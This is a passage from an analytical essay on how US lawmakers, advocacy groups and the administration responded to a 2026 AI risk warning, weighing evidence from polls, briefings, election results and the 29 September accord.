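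Safety advocates also disagreed in public about what to ask for. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accused the letter of "softpedaling" the danger. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that safety groups and Anthropic were sceptical of the Senate bill because they feared it would let companies police themselves. OpenAI was the bill's strongest supporter. The groups could have cooperated to raise the alarm while disagreeing about policy, but they did not control how Congress responded.

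### What advocates can claim

Advocates' claims of credit need the same scrutiny. Andrea (2026) reports in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* that by March 2026 the group had briefed 279 lawmakers across several countries and more than 90 US congressional offices. ControlAI also says it helped people send over 195,000 messages asking their representatives to support a ban on superintelligence. These figures show that the group was active in Congress before the alarm, but not that its briefings helped cause it.

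Comparing briefed and unbriefed offices would help show whether the briefings mattered. The 90 briefed offices are about 17% of the 535 in Congress, so if 60 members called for action and briefings made no difference, we would expect about ten of them to come from briefed offices. If 30 did, the briefings would look much more important. Because sympathetic members accept more briefings, the comparison should match members of the same party with similar records on AI. It should also use a list of briefings compiled before 8 September.

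Sanders is the most promising individual case for the advocates. Before the incident he had made a viral video about superhuman AI with Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the safety research group Palisade. In April the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described the video as part of a wider drive to persuade the public that superintelligence could end civilisation. In September Sanders said he and Representative Greg Casar would propose pausing advanced AI and banning superintelligence, which are much more distinctive of safety groups than calls for testing or incident reports. But Sanders may have made the video because he was already worried. His notes and speeches from before he met Ladish would help to show whether he was.

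Election results can exaggerate influence too. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that all 11 candidates opposed by two groups campaigning against the AI industry lost in November. A group can achieve a perfect record without changing a vote if it opposes candidates who are already likely to lose. A fairer test would compare the 11 with candidates who had similar polls and fundraising but whom the groups did not oppose.

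### What do the polls show?

The public was worried about AI, but the available polls measure different worries. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 23 September 2026) cited a recent Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. That question is much closer to Coxon's warning than Pew's, which asked whether people feel more concerned than excited about AI. Because the questions differ, comparing Politico's 63% with Pew's 52% cannot show that concern rose. Showing that would require an earlier poll with Politico's wording.

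Gage reports that 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll on election day, 3 November, called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The poll combined the two subjects, so a voter angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills counts the same as one who fears extinction. The industry also lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, which suggests that local concerns accounted for at least some of the 56%. The poll took place eight weeks after Coxon resigned, so it doesn't measure what members of Congress were hearing at that time.

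Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted the government to establish safety guardrails for AI, so almost every member of Congress had voters who wanted some kind of rule. General public support can help explain why AI was safe to discuss, but not why Democrats responded more often than Republicans.

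Advocates or their opponents may have partly caused the public concern. In June, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Bond and McDaniel, 2026) described massive spending on the midterms by rival sides of the AI industry. Gage later counted $72.3 million from political committees focused on AI, $44.4 million of it from the safety and populist side. Some of that money may have made voters more worried, and some may have gone to races where voters were already worried. Polls taken in the same districts before and after the advertisements, and in similar districts without them, would help distinguish these two possibilities.

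### Why did Republican leaders resist?

A common shock need not affect everyone equally. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN on 13 September that Congress should "not smother American innovation", and according to Gold and Wu, he preferred a "partnership" with AI companies. The House also had only a few working days left before a recess that would last until after the election. But the calendar can't fully explain his reluctance, because leaders can change it, and Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, had asked for a special session.

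Some Republicans distrusted the people giving the warnings. Prior (2026), in *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings*, reported growing doubts about why company leaders wanted urgent rules. Two days after Coxon's post, Pentagon officials dismissed the warning itself as a recurring panic about data centres, according to The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026). According to Forlini, the administration also feared losing ground to China and damaging a stock market that had risen with AI shares.

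Yet the administration had restricted new models because of their hacking abilities even before the OpenAI disclosure, and Trump's science adviser was monitoring the incident within days. Trump could reject the idea of AI taking over the world and still worry about cyberattacks. In the Senate, Thune and Cruz were writing a bill on catastrophic risks, but Republican leaders differed on whether Congress should legislate.

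Party, like prior worry about AI, can distort a test of whether ties to AI safety groups had an effect, so Republicans with ties are the most useful cases. If they spoke up more often than other Republicans with similar records, party alone would not explain the difference.

The cause of the 29 September accord is hard to establish. Trump signed it two weeks after calling the takeover risk a hoax, but a voluntary agreement fits both his opposition to regulation and Johnson's preference for partnership. Companies had their own access to the president. Common Dreams complained that Sam Altman was holding closed-door meetings in Congress and the White House days after the July incident. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote on 9 September that "the AI policy window is open, for now", and that OpenAI intended to use it. Public concern before the midterms could also have made an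 agreement attractive. The date of the accord's first draft would show whether the White House was planning an agreement before Coxon's warning.

### Did the administration's attacks change how advocates spoke?

Many advocates had adopted language that might appeal to the administration before it began attacking effective altruism in September. In the Washington Examiner's May article *From effective altruists to MAGA*, a campaigner for Humans First described AI regulation as a family-first cause that matched Trump's positions. When the AI Policy Network endorsed the Kill Switch Act in July, its president, Mark Beall, said that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". The July letter also referred to "pacing" AI rather than pausing or stopping it, which Mowshowitz thinks made it easier for people to sign.

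The September attacks cannot have caused any of this. The advocates could have been responding to earlier hostility, including Sacks's complaints in 2025, or just trying to win over Republicans and company employees. It is still unclear whether they changed their language again after mid-September. Some may have stopped mentioning extinction or effective altruism, while others may have become more outspoken because the attacks brought them attention.

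A researcher could check this by comparing what the same groups told Congress just before 14 September with what they said over the next two weeks. After 29 September, the accord and the order on "Super Intelligence" gave them other reasons to change their wording. The comparison should include groups that want AI rules but have no links to effective altruism. If only the groups with such links began to avoid talk of extinction, the attacks would be a likely cause. If both kinds did, the approaching election would explain the change at least as well.
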